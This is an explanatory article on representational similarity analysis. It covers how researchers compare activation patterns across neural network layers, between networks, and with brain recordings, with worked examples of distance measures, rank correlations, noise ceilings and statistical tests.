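# Representational similarity analysis of the layers of deep networks

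## What does it mean to compare two systems by their representations?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for comparing how two systems respond to the same set of stimuli. The systems may be two layers of an artificial neural network, two separate networks, two brain regions, or a network and a brain. For each system, the analyst measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, collects those differences in a table, and then checks how well the two tables agree. Neuroscientists introduced the method under this name in 2008 to connect brain recordings with behaviour and computer models. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to compare networks with each other.

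A representation here is the internal activity that a stimulus produces, treated as carrying information about that stimulus. The definition does not require the rest of the system to use that information.

### Units, layers and activation patterns

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers, from the input to the answer. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often a function that replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are good. AlexNet, an image classifier that did much to show the promise of deep networks, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable parameters. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, cited that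 figure to explain why deep networks are hard to understand, and added that newer networks were often much larger.

When a network processes a photograph, the activations of all the units in one layer form that layer's activation pattern for the photograph. In the next-to-last layer of AlexNet, the pattern has 4,096 entries, so 100 photographs give a table of 100 rows and 4,096 columns. The rest of the analysis is based on this table. The patterns can also be understood geometrically. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes this approach for brains, with each neuron as one axis of a space and each activation pattern as a point in it. Stimuli with similar patterns lie close together.

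Analysts can have to choose which list of numbers represents a picture in a given layer. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, a tutorial with code, Theiss (2024) extracts patterns from four image classifiers, one of them a vision transformer. The transformer cuts each picture into 196 patches, and each layer produces a list of 768 numbers for every patch, plus one extra list for the picture as a whole. Theiss keeps only the extra list. Another analyst could average over the patches instead, and would then be studying a somewhat different object under the same name.

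All four of those classifiers are feedforward networks. A feedforward network computes its layers in order, once per input, and passes each result only to later layers. Each layer therefore has exactly one activation pattern per photograph and no time course. In a recurrent network, units also receive earlier activity from their own layer or from later ones, so the pattern keeps changing even while the photograph stays the same. Brains are recurrent, so a brain region has a series of activation patterns for one photograph.

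### What the recordings measure

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and every unit's activation for any input. As Barrett and colleagues stressed, neuroscientists have no such access to the brain. They work with several partial views of it.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow local neural activity. It divides the tissue into small boxes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres on a side, and the signal from each voxel combines the activity of a great many neurons. Because the blood takes seconds to respond, fMRI locates differences in activity well but times them poorly. Blood flow also blurs the spatial detail. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007) listed blurring, distortion and displacement of fine activity patterns among the obstacles to high-resolution work.

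Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that neural currents produce outside the head, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Both track activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly. Every sensor receives a mixture of signals from many places, so researchers can often trace a signal only to within centimetres.

Intracranial recordings use electrodes on or inside the brain. They measure activity with millisecond timing and a spatial precision of millimetres, or of single cells, but only at the few spots where there are electrodes. Human participants are patients whose surgeons implanted the electrodes for treatment, so those spots depend on medical need.

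A voxel gives a local average of neural activity, and an electrode array gives a sparse sample. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, argued that a test of a brain model should simulate that difference explicitly. Here it is enough that all these instruments produce a list of numbers for each stimulus, one per measuring channel. That list is the brain's activation pattern as the instrument records it.

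### The correspondence problem

Suppose we want to know whether AlexNet and the vision transformer represent the same 100 photographs similarly. We cannot correlate their activations directly, because AlexNet's list has 4,096 entries, the transformer's has 768, and nothing determines which entry in one corresponds to which in the other.

Having the same number of units does not make two layers comparable unit by unit. Shuffling the units within a layer of a trained network, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, so "unit 17" is a label with no meaning outside that network. If two networks of identical design start training from different random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 17 to do the same thing in both. Neuroscientists call this the correspondence problem. It is worse between a network and a brain, because each unit would have to be matched to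 a voxel, which averages over many neurons.

Better instruments cannot remove the problem either. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) pointed out that no neuron-to-neuron match between individuals can exist, because different individuals have different numbers of neurons. They compared a fine-grained pattern to a fingerprint, which is unique to its owner, and the region that contains it to a finger, which does the same job in everybody.

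One approach is to estimate a correspondence between the two systems. An encoding model, for example, uses regression to predict the activity of each voxel or neuron from a weighted sum of network units. The weights must be estimated from data, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit pointed out that establishing such a mapping is difficult and generally requires a separate set of measurements.

Individual activations can't be compared across systems, so RSA compares the relations among stimuli instead. *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* gives the example that brain activity for a robin and a sparrow may be more alike than activity for a robin and a penguin. This relation is defined entirely in one brain's own units, and the same relation may or may not hold in a network.

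Some invented numbers make the step concrete. System A has two units and responds to a robin with (9, 1), to a sparrow with (8, 2) and to a penguin with (2, 7). System B has three units and responds with (0, 4, 6), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 0, 1). Nobody can correlate a pair with a triple. But within each system one can take two birds, subtract their activations unit by unit, and add up the sizes of the differences:

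| Pair of stimuli | Difference within system A | Difference within system B |
|---|---|---|
| robin and sparrow | 2 | 2 |
| sparrow and penguin | 11 | 13 |
| robin and penguin | 13 | 15 |

Both columns now have one entry per pair of birds, in the same order, and no entries for individual units, so they can be correlated like any two columns of numbers. Here they rise together, so the two systems arrange the three birds in much the same way. Laying out a column as a square, with the stimuli along both sides, gives a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and RSA consists of correlating two RDMs. Real analyses use better-chosen distances and far more stimuli.

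Theiss points out that RSA avoids the correspondence problem without solving it, since the analysis doesn't show which unit of A corresponds to which unit of B. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, observe that once only the arrangement of the stimuli remains, every conclusion depends on which stimuli were included and how the analyst grouped them. The rows of an RDM are its conditions, and fields differ on what a condition is. In machine learning, it is usually a single input, such as one image. In neuroscience, it is typically a stimulus averaged over repeated presentations, because one presentation is too noisy, and in some studies a condition pools a whole category.

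### From psychology to neuroscience to machine learning

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that researchers should look for a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their mental representations, rather than a resemblance between each object and its representation. Nothing in the mind has to be square when a person thinks of a square, but squares and rectangles should have more similar mental representations than squares and green flashes do. They called the match between relations a second-order isomorphism and the direct resemblance a first-order isomorphism. An RDM is a way of writing down the second-order kind for a measured system.

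The techniques used in RSA, and even their application to artificial networks, predate RSA itself. Psychologists had long worked with tables of similarity judgements, and by the late 1990s a few researchers were applying the same techniques to fMRI patterns. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell correlated the dissimilarity structures of hidden units in small artificial networks, which Kriegeskorte (2009) acknowledged in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*.

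Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) added a general framework in *Representational similarity analysis*. They saw systems neuroscience as three branches, the measurement of brain activity, the measurement of behaviour, and computational modelling, that had no common format for comparing their results. Representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) could provide one, because an RDM can be computed from a brain scan, a model, or a set of human judgements about which pictures look alike. They demonstrated the framework by relating fMRI patterns from early visual cortex and from a face-sensitive region to models of widely varying complexity.

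The monkey study from the same year is the more striking demonstration because the two datasets had almost nothing in common except the pictures. Two monkeys and four humans viewed the same 92 images of objects. In the monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 single neurons, one at a time, in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In the humans, the researchers used fMRI and selected 316 voxels in the corresponding region. There is no sensible way to match the neurons to the voxels, but the researchers could calculate a dissimilarity for each of the 4,186 pairs of images in each species and compare the two resulting tables. The tables matched well. In both species, the response patterns split into animate and inanimate objects, with faces and bodies forming separate clusters among the animate ones.

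Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that the dissimilarities within categories matched between the species too, so the correlation did not come from this coarse split alone. They also compared the species image by image, and about two-thirds of the images had significantly consistent relations to the rest. The two worst matches were an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two images that the human participants later described as ambiguous. This small detail would be hard to explain if the match came only from crude visual features.

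RDM comparisons can also include timing. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* uses 118 images and builds one RDM for each brain region in fMRI, one for each millisecond in MEG and one for each layer of a network, so that any two can be compared. Behaviour can be compared in the same way. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, human similarity judgements correlate with MEG patterns from as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appears, and with fMRI patterns most strongly in ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, both of which are involved in vision.

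Machine learning researchers faced their own version of the correspondence problem and adopted RSA largely unchanged. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues recommended it for comparing networks, alongside methods that search for correlated directions in two sets of activations. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, by 2026 researchers routinely made claims of the form "model A represents this more like B than C does" when comparing successive layers, networks that differ only in their random starting weights, or networks with brains. Several other measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), now compete with RSA.

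### Present, arranged alike, or used

Researchers often conflate three claims about representations: that a layer contains some information, that two systems arrange that information similarly, and that a system uses it. Each claim needs a different test, and a positive result for one doesn't establish the others.

Researchers usually test whether a layer contains particular information by training a classifier on its activation patterns, which is called decoding. If the classifier can tell whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two. The classifier is normally linear, meaning that it separates the patterns with a flat boundary, so success also shows that the information is easy to read out.

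A linear classifier can separate two categories in many different arrangements. Kriegeskorte and Kievit drew several hypothetical ones: two tight clusters far apart, a single cloud that a line happens to divide, and two parallel rows in which each item faces its partner. The categories are linearly separable in all of these, but the RDMs look very different. Their review also describes an fMRI study of colour by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger. Patterns in primary visual cortex (V1) clustered strongly by colour, which suggests that a classifier could decode colour from them. But the distances among colours in V1 did not match human perception, in which orange is close to red and far from blue. The distances in V4, a later visual area, did match perception, a difference between the two areas that decoding alone would not have revealed.

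The arrangement of items in a layer is relevant to how the system uses the information, because a later stage can easily treat items that lie close together as one group. But the arrangement can't establish that the system uses the information at all, since it might have no effect on what the system does next. Two systems could share an unused arrangement, and their RDMs would correlate just as well as if both used it.

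Showing that a system uses the information in a representation requires intervening on it. This is straightforward in a network, where researchers can silence some units and see whether the output suffers, a technique called ablation. Barrett and colleagues reviewed experiments from 2018 that ablated image classifiers unit by unit, after measuring how selectively each unit responded to one class of picture. Most units had hardly any effect on overall accuracy when silenced, and a unit's selectivity had little relationship to its effect, although one would expect units with an obvious "meaning" to matter most. A follow-up that looked at the worst-hit class instead of average accuracy found a weak link, with a correlation of about −0.22. Some selective units were critical for their class, but many were not.

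Those experiments concerned single units in the image classifiers of the time, whereas RSA works with patterns spread over whole layers. The same reasoning still applies, because a measurement of activity, however detailed, does not show what would happen if the activity were different. An analyst can test this in a network by changing the activity, but that is rarely possible in a human brain, which is why so much of the evidence connecting networks to brains consists of correlations between RDMs.

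## How is a representational similarity analysis carried out?

A representational similarity analysis begins with a set of conditions and ends with a correlation and a statistical test of that correlation. The steps are the same for a network layer and a brain region, but most of the statistical methods were developed to handle noise in brain recordings, which network activations usually don't have.

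### Conditions and activation patterns

K conditions give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 images make 6 pairs and 100 images make 4,950. An image classifier normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same photograph, so one pass per image is enough, whereas brain recordings need repeated presentations. Researchers sometimes still average network activations when they are more interested in a task factor than in individual inputs. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), for example, the researchers sorted trials by context, response and outcome, discarded the incorrect ones, and averaged the rest into eight patterns.

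The analyst then extracts one activation pattern per condition. In a fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, the activations already form a list. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid of one learned filter's responses across positions in the image. ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers in Theiss's tutorial *Representational similarity analysis*, ends its convolutional part with 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 positions. Flattening them into one list gives 100,352 numbers per image, while averaging each map over its positions gives 2,048.

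Flattening and averaging can produce different RDMs. Flattening preserves position, so a dog on the left of the picture and the same dog on the right may produce very different patterns. Averaging removes most of that difference. Neither choice is wrong, but a study's results are hard to interpret if it doesn't report which was used.

Analysts must make a similar decision with transformers. A vision transformer has a separate list of numbers for every patch, and a language model has one for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If a language model processes text from left to right, analysts often use the list at the last token, since only that position can draw on the entire text. The usual alternative is to average the lists over all tokens.

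For brain data, the pattern is an estimate. An fMRI experiment typically consists of several scanner runs, and a regression on each run's time series gives one response per voxel and condition. With MEG, researchers can average the signal over a time window. Keeping the estimates from different runs separate is useful because the best way to remove noise from the distances requires them.

### Distance formulas

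Write x and y for the activation patterns of two conditions, each with P entries. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, extended to P dimensions:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_P − y_P)²]

In the next-to-last layer of AlexNet, Theiss found a distance of 79.44 between the first two of his 100 images. That number means little until we compare it with the distances between other pairs of images in the same layer.

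The correlation distance is

d(x, y) = 1 − r(x, y)

where r is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns, computed across units. It runs from 0 for patterns that rise and fall together to 2 for exact opposites. It ignores the average level of each pattern and its overall strength. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0, although their Euclidean distance is about 3.7.

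Correlation distance ignores differences in overall response strength, which can be useful if one image has higher contrast than another and activates every unit more strongly. But it also magnifies differences between weak patterns. For example, the patterns (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) are only 0.14 apart in Euclidean distance, yet their correlation distance is 1.5. In a brain recording, two stimuli that evoke no response leave only noise, and the correlation between two noise patterns is near 0. Their correlation distance is therefore near 1, which looks like a substantial difference.

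The Mahalanobis distance takes account of the noise in the measuring channels. Its square is

d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

Here x − y is the list of differences, ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ is the noise covariance matrix, a table of how much the noise in each channel varies and how much the noise in each pair of channels varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to unreliable channels and to pairs of channels with shared noise. If Σ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula reduces to the squared Euclidean distance.

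Σ is difficult to estimate because a region of 300 voxels has 45,150 separate variances and covariances, often far more than the data can determine. Analysts therefore use shrinkage, which takes a weighted average of the estimate and a simpler table that contains only the variances. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* that a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 on the simpler table works well for fMRI.

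### Why noise makes distances too large

Suppose two images produce exactly the same response in a voxel, and noise adds either +1 or −1 to the measured difference, with equal probability. The true difference is 0, but the square of the measured difference is always 1. Averaging over more voxels doesn't remove this error, because it is always positive.

Now suppose that the true difference is 2. The measured difference is 3 or 1, its square is 9 or 1, and the average is 5 instead of 4. The excess is again 1, the variance of the noise. In general, if δ is the true difference and ξ the noise, then

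(δ + ξ)² = δ² + 2δξ + ξ²

The middle term averages out to zero because positive and negative noise cancel. The last term can't cancel, because a square is never negative.

Cross-validation avoids the problem by multiplying two independent measurements of the difference instead of squaring one. With a true difference of 2, two runs could measure 3 and 3, 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 1 and 1. The products are 9, 3, 3 and 1, and their average is 4, the true squared difference. With a true difference of 0, the products are +1 and −1 equally often, so the noise from the separate runs cancels and the average is 0.

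Applying this to the Mahalanobis distance gives the cross-validated Mahalanobis, or "crossnobis", dissimilarity. For two runs, labelled 1 and 2, it is

d(x, y) = (x⁽¹⁾ − y⁽¹⁾)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x⁽²⁾ − y⁽²⁾)

With more than two runs, the analyst averages this product over all pairs of different runs. Many analysts also divide by the number of channels to make regions of different sizes comparable. The result can be negative, unlike a true distance. Negative values have to stay in the analysis, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the upward bias.

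Bias in the distances of an RDM matters mainly when it is uneven, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change a correlation. A condition that lost trials to errors has a noisier average, so all its distances are too large. Two conditions that always followed each other in the scanner share some noise, so the distance between them is too small.

Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated the second case with four conditions. One hypothesis grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The data were pure noise, with a correlation of only 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. Ordinary distances nevertheless favoured the first hypothesis in 76.8% of the simulations, whereas cross-validated distances favoured the two hypotheses equally often.

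Cross-validation makes distance estimates more variable because it discards the products of each run with itself. When the true distance is zero, the variance grows by a factor of M/(M − 1) for M runs, so it doubles with two runs and rises by about 11% with ten. In simulations by Diedrichsen and colleagues with real signal and correlated noise, cross-validated distances identified the right hypothesis less often than ordinary distances with two runs, but more often with three or more. When the noise was independent and the hypotheses differed only in their grouping, ordinary distances did better throughout.

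In *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues recommend the crossnobis distance for fMRI, based on a 2016 comparison of distance measures by Walther and colleagues. Walther and colleagues also found correlation distances harder to interpret in terms of whether a classifier could tell two conditions apart. If a layer's activations contain no noise, there is no bias to remove, so an ordinary distance is sufficient.

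### An example with four images

Suppose an analyst compares one layer of a network with the brain using four images, A, B, C and D. For the layer, the analyst computes correlation distances between the images' activation patterns. For the brain, the analyst uses MEG signals to train a classifier to distinguish the two images in each pair, and takes the classifier's percentage accuracy as the dissimilarity. Accuracy is near 50 (chance) for pairs the classifier confuses and near 100 for pairs with very different signals.

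| Pair | Layer dissimilarity | Rank | Brain dissimilarity (%) | Rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.1 | 1 | 55 | 2 | −1 |
| A–C | 0.5 | 4 | 90 | 5 | −1 |
| A–D | 0.6 | 5 | 80 | 4 | 1 |
| B–C | 0.4 | 3 | 75 | 3 | 0 |
| B–D | 0.7 | 6 | 95 | 6 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.3 | 2 | 52 | 1 | 1 |

The six pairs make up the upper triangle of each RDM. The analyst leaves out the lower triangle, which repeats the same numbers, and the diagonal, which compares each image with itself. Including the diagonal would artificially raise the score, because its values are zero in every RDM of this kind.

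Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, uses only the ranks. With n pairs and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4 and n is 6, so rho = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. The order of the six pairs is almost identical in the layer and the brain. The two orders differ only in which pair is closest and in whether A is further from C or from D.

The analyst never had to match a unit to a sensor. The dissimilarities also differ in scale, which is one reason for using ranks.

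### How to correlate two RDMs

A rank correlation assumes only that larger dissimilarities in one system go with larger ones in the other. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, prefer this weak assumption for most purposes. An fMRI signal may distort neural distances nonlinearly, in which case we can't expect a model of the neurons to predict the exact sizes of the measured distances.

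Spearman's rho has a weakness when an RDM contains ties, and a hypothesis RDM based on categories contains many. For example, a theory that puts A and B in one category and C and D in another predicts a dissimilarity of 0 for A–B and C–D, and of 1 for the other four pairs. Rho hardly penalizes the theory for not predicting the order of those four pairs.

Kendall's tau-a compares two RDMs by checking every pair of entries. It adds 1 if both RDMs order the pair the same way, subtracts 1 if they order it oppositely, and divides the sum by the number of pairs. A tie adds nothing but still counts as a pair. The six entries in the example make 15 pairs. The layer and the brain agree on 13 and disagree on 2, so tau-a is 11/15, or 0.73. The category hypothesis predicts an order for only 8 of the 15 pairs. All 8 predictions are correct, but the 7 ties lower its tau-a to 8/15, or 0.53.

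| Predictor of the brain RDM | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-a | rho-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Category hypothesis | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Nili and colleagues found that the difference can reverse a conclusion. They simulated brain data from a known RDM and then compared several candidates, including the true one. Two category models scored significantly higher than the true model with Spearman's rho, but the true model scored highest with tau-a. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compared category RDMs with RDMs from vision models, so it used tau-a. Tau-a is slow to compute for large RDMs, so Schütt and colleagues introduced rho-a, the measure in the last column, as a faster substitute. Rho-a is the average value Spearman's rho would have if ties were broken at random.

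If a model predicts the sizes of the dissimilarities as well as their order, a rank correlation discards useful information. The Pearson correlation uses the sizes but ignores their common scale and any additive constant. Cosine similarity ignores only the scale, so a prediction of zero dissimilarity also counts. Cosine similarity therefore makes sense only with cross-validated or noise-free distances, whose zero is meaningful.

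Entries of an RDM that share a condition are correlated, but all these measures treat them as separate pieces of evidence. For example, the entries for A–B and A–C both depend on the measurement of A, so noise that pushes A's pattern away from the rest increases both. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated that two distances that share a condition have a correlation of 0.25 even when all the patterns have equal and independent noise and no true differences.

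Whitening corrects for this overlap. If d is the list of measured dissimilarities, m the list that a model predicts, and V the table of how the errors in d vary together, the whitened cosine similarity is

(dᵀ V⁻¹ m) / √[(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)(mᵀ V⁻¹ m)]

The inverse of V gives less weight to the combinations of distances that noise changes most. With 40 conditions, the average of all distances has 40 times the variance of most other combinations, but without whitening it would get the same weight. In earlier simulations by the same group, tests that ignored the overlap chose the correct model 3 to 12% less often than the best possible test.

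Diedrichsen and colleagues concluded that whitening often helps and never hurts. Schütt and colleagues later tested whitening on recordings from six visual areas of the mouse brain. Whitened measures were better on average, but some areas were slightly easier to identify without whitening. Whitened cosine scores also tend to be high for nearly any model, often close to 1, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it would be for a rank correlation. A more useful baseline is the score of a null model that predicts the same distance for every pair.

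### How high could the score go?

A brain RDM contains noise, and people's brains differ, so even the true model wouldn't score 1. The noise ceiling estimates what the true model would score on the available data, usually as a lower and an upper bound.

For the upper bound, the analyst averages all participants' RDMs and correlates the average with each participant's RDM. If the score is Spearman's rho, the analyst first converts each RDM to ranks. No RDM can have a higher mean correlation with these participants' RDMs than the average does. But the average contains some of the participants' noise, so it fits their RDMs better than the true model would.

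For the lower bound, the analyst leaves out one participant, averages the other participants' RDMs, and correlates that average with the RDM of the participant left out. The analyst repeats this for every participant and takes the mean, which gives a score without the overfitting. This score tends to be too low because an average over a limited number of people is still noisy. Some studies report only this bound. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* did so for fMRI responses to sounds, and repeated the calculation over ten random splits of the sounds.

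A score that seems low can still fall within the noise ceiling. In *Top-down modulation of visual action perception*, an fMRI study with 24 conditions, a hypothesis RDM based on the participants' task had a tau-a-style Kendall correlation of only 0.24 with activity in the right premotor cortex. The noise ceiling there ran from 0.23 to 0.31, so this simple hypothesis may have fit the data as well as the true model would.

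Nili and colleagues advise researchers to look for a better model when the best one falls short of the noise ceiling, and to collect better data when it reaches a ceiling far below 1. They also warn against formally comparing candidates with unequal noise. For example, a network's RDM and a second brain region's RDM can both be candidates for explaining a first region, but measurement noise puts the second region's RDM at a disadvantage.

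### Testing the result

A rho of 0.886 from four images could arise by chance. If the six dissimilarities were independent, 12 of the 720 ways to shuffle them would give a rho at least as high, which is a p-value of 0.017.

The independence assumption is false, so the correct test shuffles the images instead. The analyst reassigns the four image names in one RDM, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputes rho for each of the 24 possible assignments. The real assignment gives the highest rho, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. With four images, even a perfect correlation could not give a lower p-value. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven images in principle, and set it at 20 in their software.

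Shuffling shows whether two RDMs are related in the people measured. To generalize to other people, researchers can compute the correlation separately for each participant and test whether these correlations are reliably above zero. Nili and colleagues made this the default when there are at least 12 participants.

Most claims, such as that layer 5 matches a brain region better than layer 3, are meant to hold for stimuli beyond the ones tested. Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when a statistical test ignores the variation between stimuli. They built two models that performed equally well over a pool of 1,000 conditions, then drew a smaller set of conditions for each simulated experiment. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% should have found a difference between the models in at most 5% of experiments. Tests that considered only the variation between participants found one in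 up to 60% of experiments with 40 participants.

Adding participants made the error worse. In any small set of pictures, one of the two models will do slightly better by chance. Testing more participants measures that difference more precisely but gives no information about how the models would do with other pictures.

A bootstrap over stimuli estimates how much the scores would vary with new images. The computer draws a new set of images from the original set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the scores. It repeats this many times and uses the spread of the scores as the estimate. When an image appears more than once, the analyst has to exclude the distances between its copies.

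A bootstrap over participants and stimuli together might seem the obvious next step, but Schütt and colleagues showed that the simple version counts the measurement noise three times. Write S for the variance due to participants, C for the variance due to conditions and N for the variance due to noise. Resampling participants alone gives roughly S + N, resampling conditions alone gives C + N, and resampling both gives S + C + 3N. The right answer is S + C + N, which one can recover from the three:

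2 × [(S + N) + (C + N)] − (S + C + 3N) = S + C + N

This corrected bootstrap was accurate in their simulations with at least 20 participants and 40 conditions. They also generated artificial fMRI data from one layer of AlexNet, compared every layer with the data, and used the bootstrap to test whether RSA could identify the source. A wrong layer scored significantly better than the right one in only 0.3% of the simulations, though they note that the rate would rise with more similar candidates. In these simulations the scores varied more between sets of images than between participants, so adding images improved the comparison more than adding participants did.

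Some experiments don't need to generalize over conditions. For example, a study of how motor cortex represents the five fingers includes every finger. A comparison between two networks has no participants, although networks trained from different random starting weights can play a similar role. The images used in the comparison are still a sample, so generalizing beyond them requires the same caution.

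A correlation above zero is only weak evidence for a model, whichever test researchers use. Physically similar pictures tend to produce similar patterns in almost any visual system, so most models produce one. Comparisons with rival models and with the noise ceiling are more informative.

### Reweighting features and layers

So far, every unit in a layer has contributed equally to the distances. A brain region might contain the same features in different proportions, for example with many neurons that respond to faces and few that respond to texture. Reweighting the layer's features lets the analyst adjust these proportions before comparing the layer with the brain region.

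The squared Euclidean distance makes it easy to reweight a layer's units to fit a target RDM, because it is a sum over units. The layer's RDM is the sum of the RDMs that each unit would produce alone, so an analyst can give each unit's RDM a weight and fit the weights to the target. Multiplying a unit's RDM by 4 has the same effect as doubling its activations. The weights can't be negative, since no rescaling of a unit could produce a negative squared distance. The same method can combine the RDMs of several layers.

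Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, applied representational similarity analysis to AlexNet and to VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier. They used the networks' layers to predict a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) from 16 people who had arranged 92 pictures on a screen by similarity. They assigned one weight to each unit in fully connected layers and one to each feature map in convolutional layers. They fitted the weights on 84 pictures, predicted the distances among the other 8, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair.

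Reweighting improved predictions from most fully connected layers and the late convolutional layers. It did not improve predictions from the early and intermediate layers, which suggests that those layers lacked the features needed to predict the judgments. Models built from category labels predicted the judgments better than any layer did, even after the layers were reweighted.

A fully connected layer of AlexNet with 4,096 units needs 4,096 weights, but 84 pictures supply only 3,486 distances to fit them to. Without a constraint on the weights, such a model could fit the noise. Jozwik and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and tested the model only on pictures they had not used to fit it.

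Schütt and colleagues hold out participants as well as pictures, since weights can also fit the peculiarities of particular people. This leaves little data for each test. If an analyst divides 40 images into five groups of 8, each test covers just 28 distances, and the distances between images in separate groups are never evaluated. The analyst also has to refit the model for every one of the thousands of bootstrap samples.

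Reweighting also changes the test from whether a layer arranges the images as the brain does to whether it would do so under some rescaling of its features. The reweighted test is easier to pass, and two layers with quite different raw geometries could both pass it.

Still, a fixed comparison isn't always safer. In another simulation, Schütt and colleagues made artificial voxels that averaged over neighbouring units of an AlexNet layer, as real voxels average over neurons. Analyses that ignored the averaging systematically picked the wrong layer, but models with a few adjustable settings for its size and type could recover the right one. Fitting a few parameters to account for a known property of the instrument is much easier to justify than fitting thousands of free weights.

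### Current software

Researchers no longer need to program these steps themselves, because the free Python package rsatoolbox includes cross-validated distances, whitened comparisons and the corrected bootstrap. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues describe its updated version in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. The journal eLife has published the paper as a preprint with public reviews, in a version not yet revised.

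*MNE-RSA* (van Vliet, Appelhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents a package for EEG, MEG and fMRI that works with MNE-Python, a widely used program for analysing brain signals. The package can run a searchlight, which repeats the whole analysis on one small patch of the brain after another. In the paper's code example, the model RDM comes from a face-recognition network. The package compares it with activity across the cortex during the first half-second after each picture, using patches with a radius of two centimetres and a sliding time window.

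Researchers using the software still have to choose the measures themselves. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest starting with what the model predicts. If it predicts only the order of the dissimilarities, a rank correlation is appropriate, and otherwise a whitened measure is. They then ask whether the noise is equal and independent across conditions. If it isn't, the distances need cross-validation, which requires at least two independent measurements of each condition, so researchers have to plan the repetitions before they start recording.

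## How does RSA differ from other similarity measures?

RSA compares two systems using the distances between the activation patterns that different stimuli produce in each. Other measures start from the same patterns but can give very different scores for the same two layers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their invariances, the changes to a representation, such as a rotation, that leave the score unchanged. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences between two representations should count.

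### Four other ways to compare two layers

In the formulas below, X is the table of activations for one system, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Y is the same kind of table for the other system, with the stimuli in the same order. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean from that column. ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X.

Linear regression predicts each unit in X from a weighted sum of the units in Y. If B is the table of weights that fits best, the score is

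R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

A score of 1 means that Y predicts X perfectly. Encoding models apply the same idea to brain data, and studies that compare measures often call this approach linear predictivity. The score depends on direction, since Y may predict X better than X predicts Y.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has used up the smaller system. With p pairs and correlations r₁ to r_p, the score is their average:

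CCA = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_p) / p

Some studies average the squared correlations instead. CCA is sensitive to small disturbances when a layer varies much less in some directions than in others, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore removes the weak directions first. It ranks each layer's principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which its patterns vary, from the most variance to the least. It keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and applies the CCA formula to what remains:

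SVCCA = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_c) / c

Here c is the number of components kept in the layer with fewer of them, and the correlations come from the reduced tables.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products between stimuli. To get the inner product of two activation patterns, one multiplies them unit by unit and adds up the results. The linear version of CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

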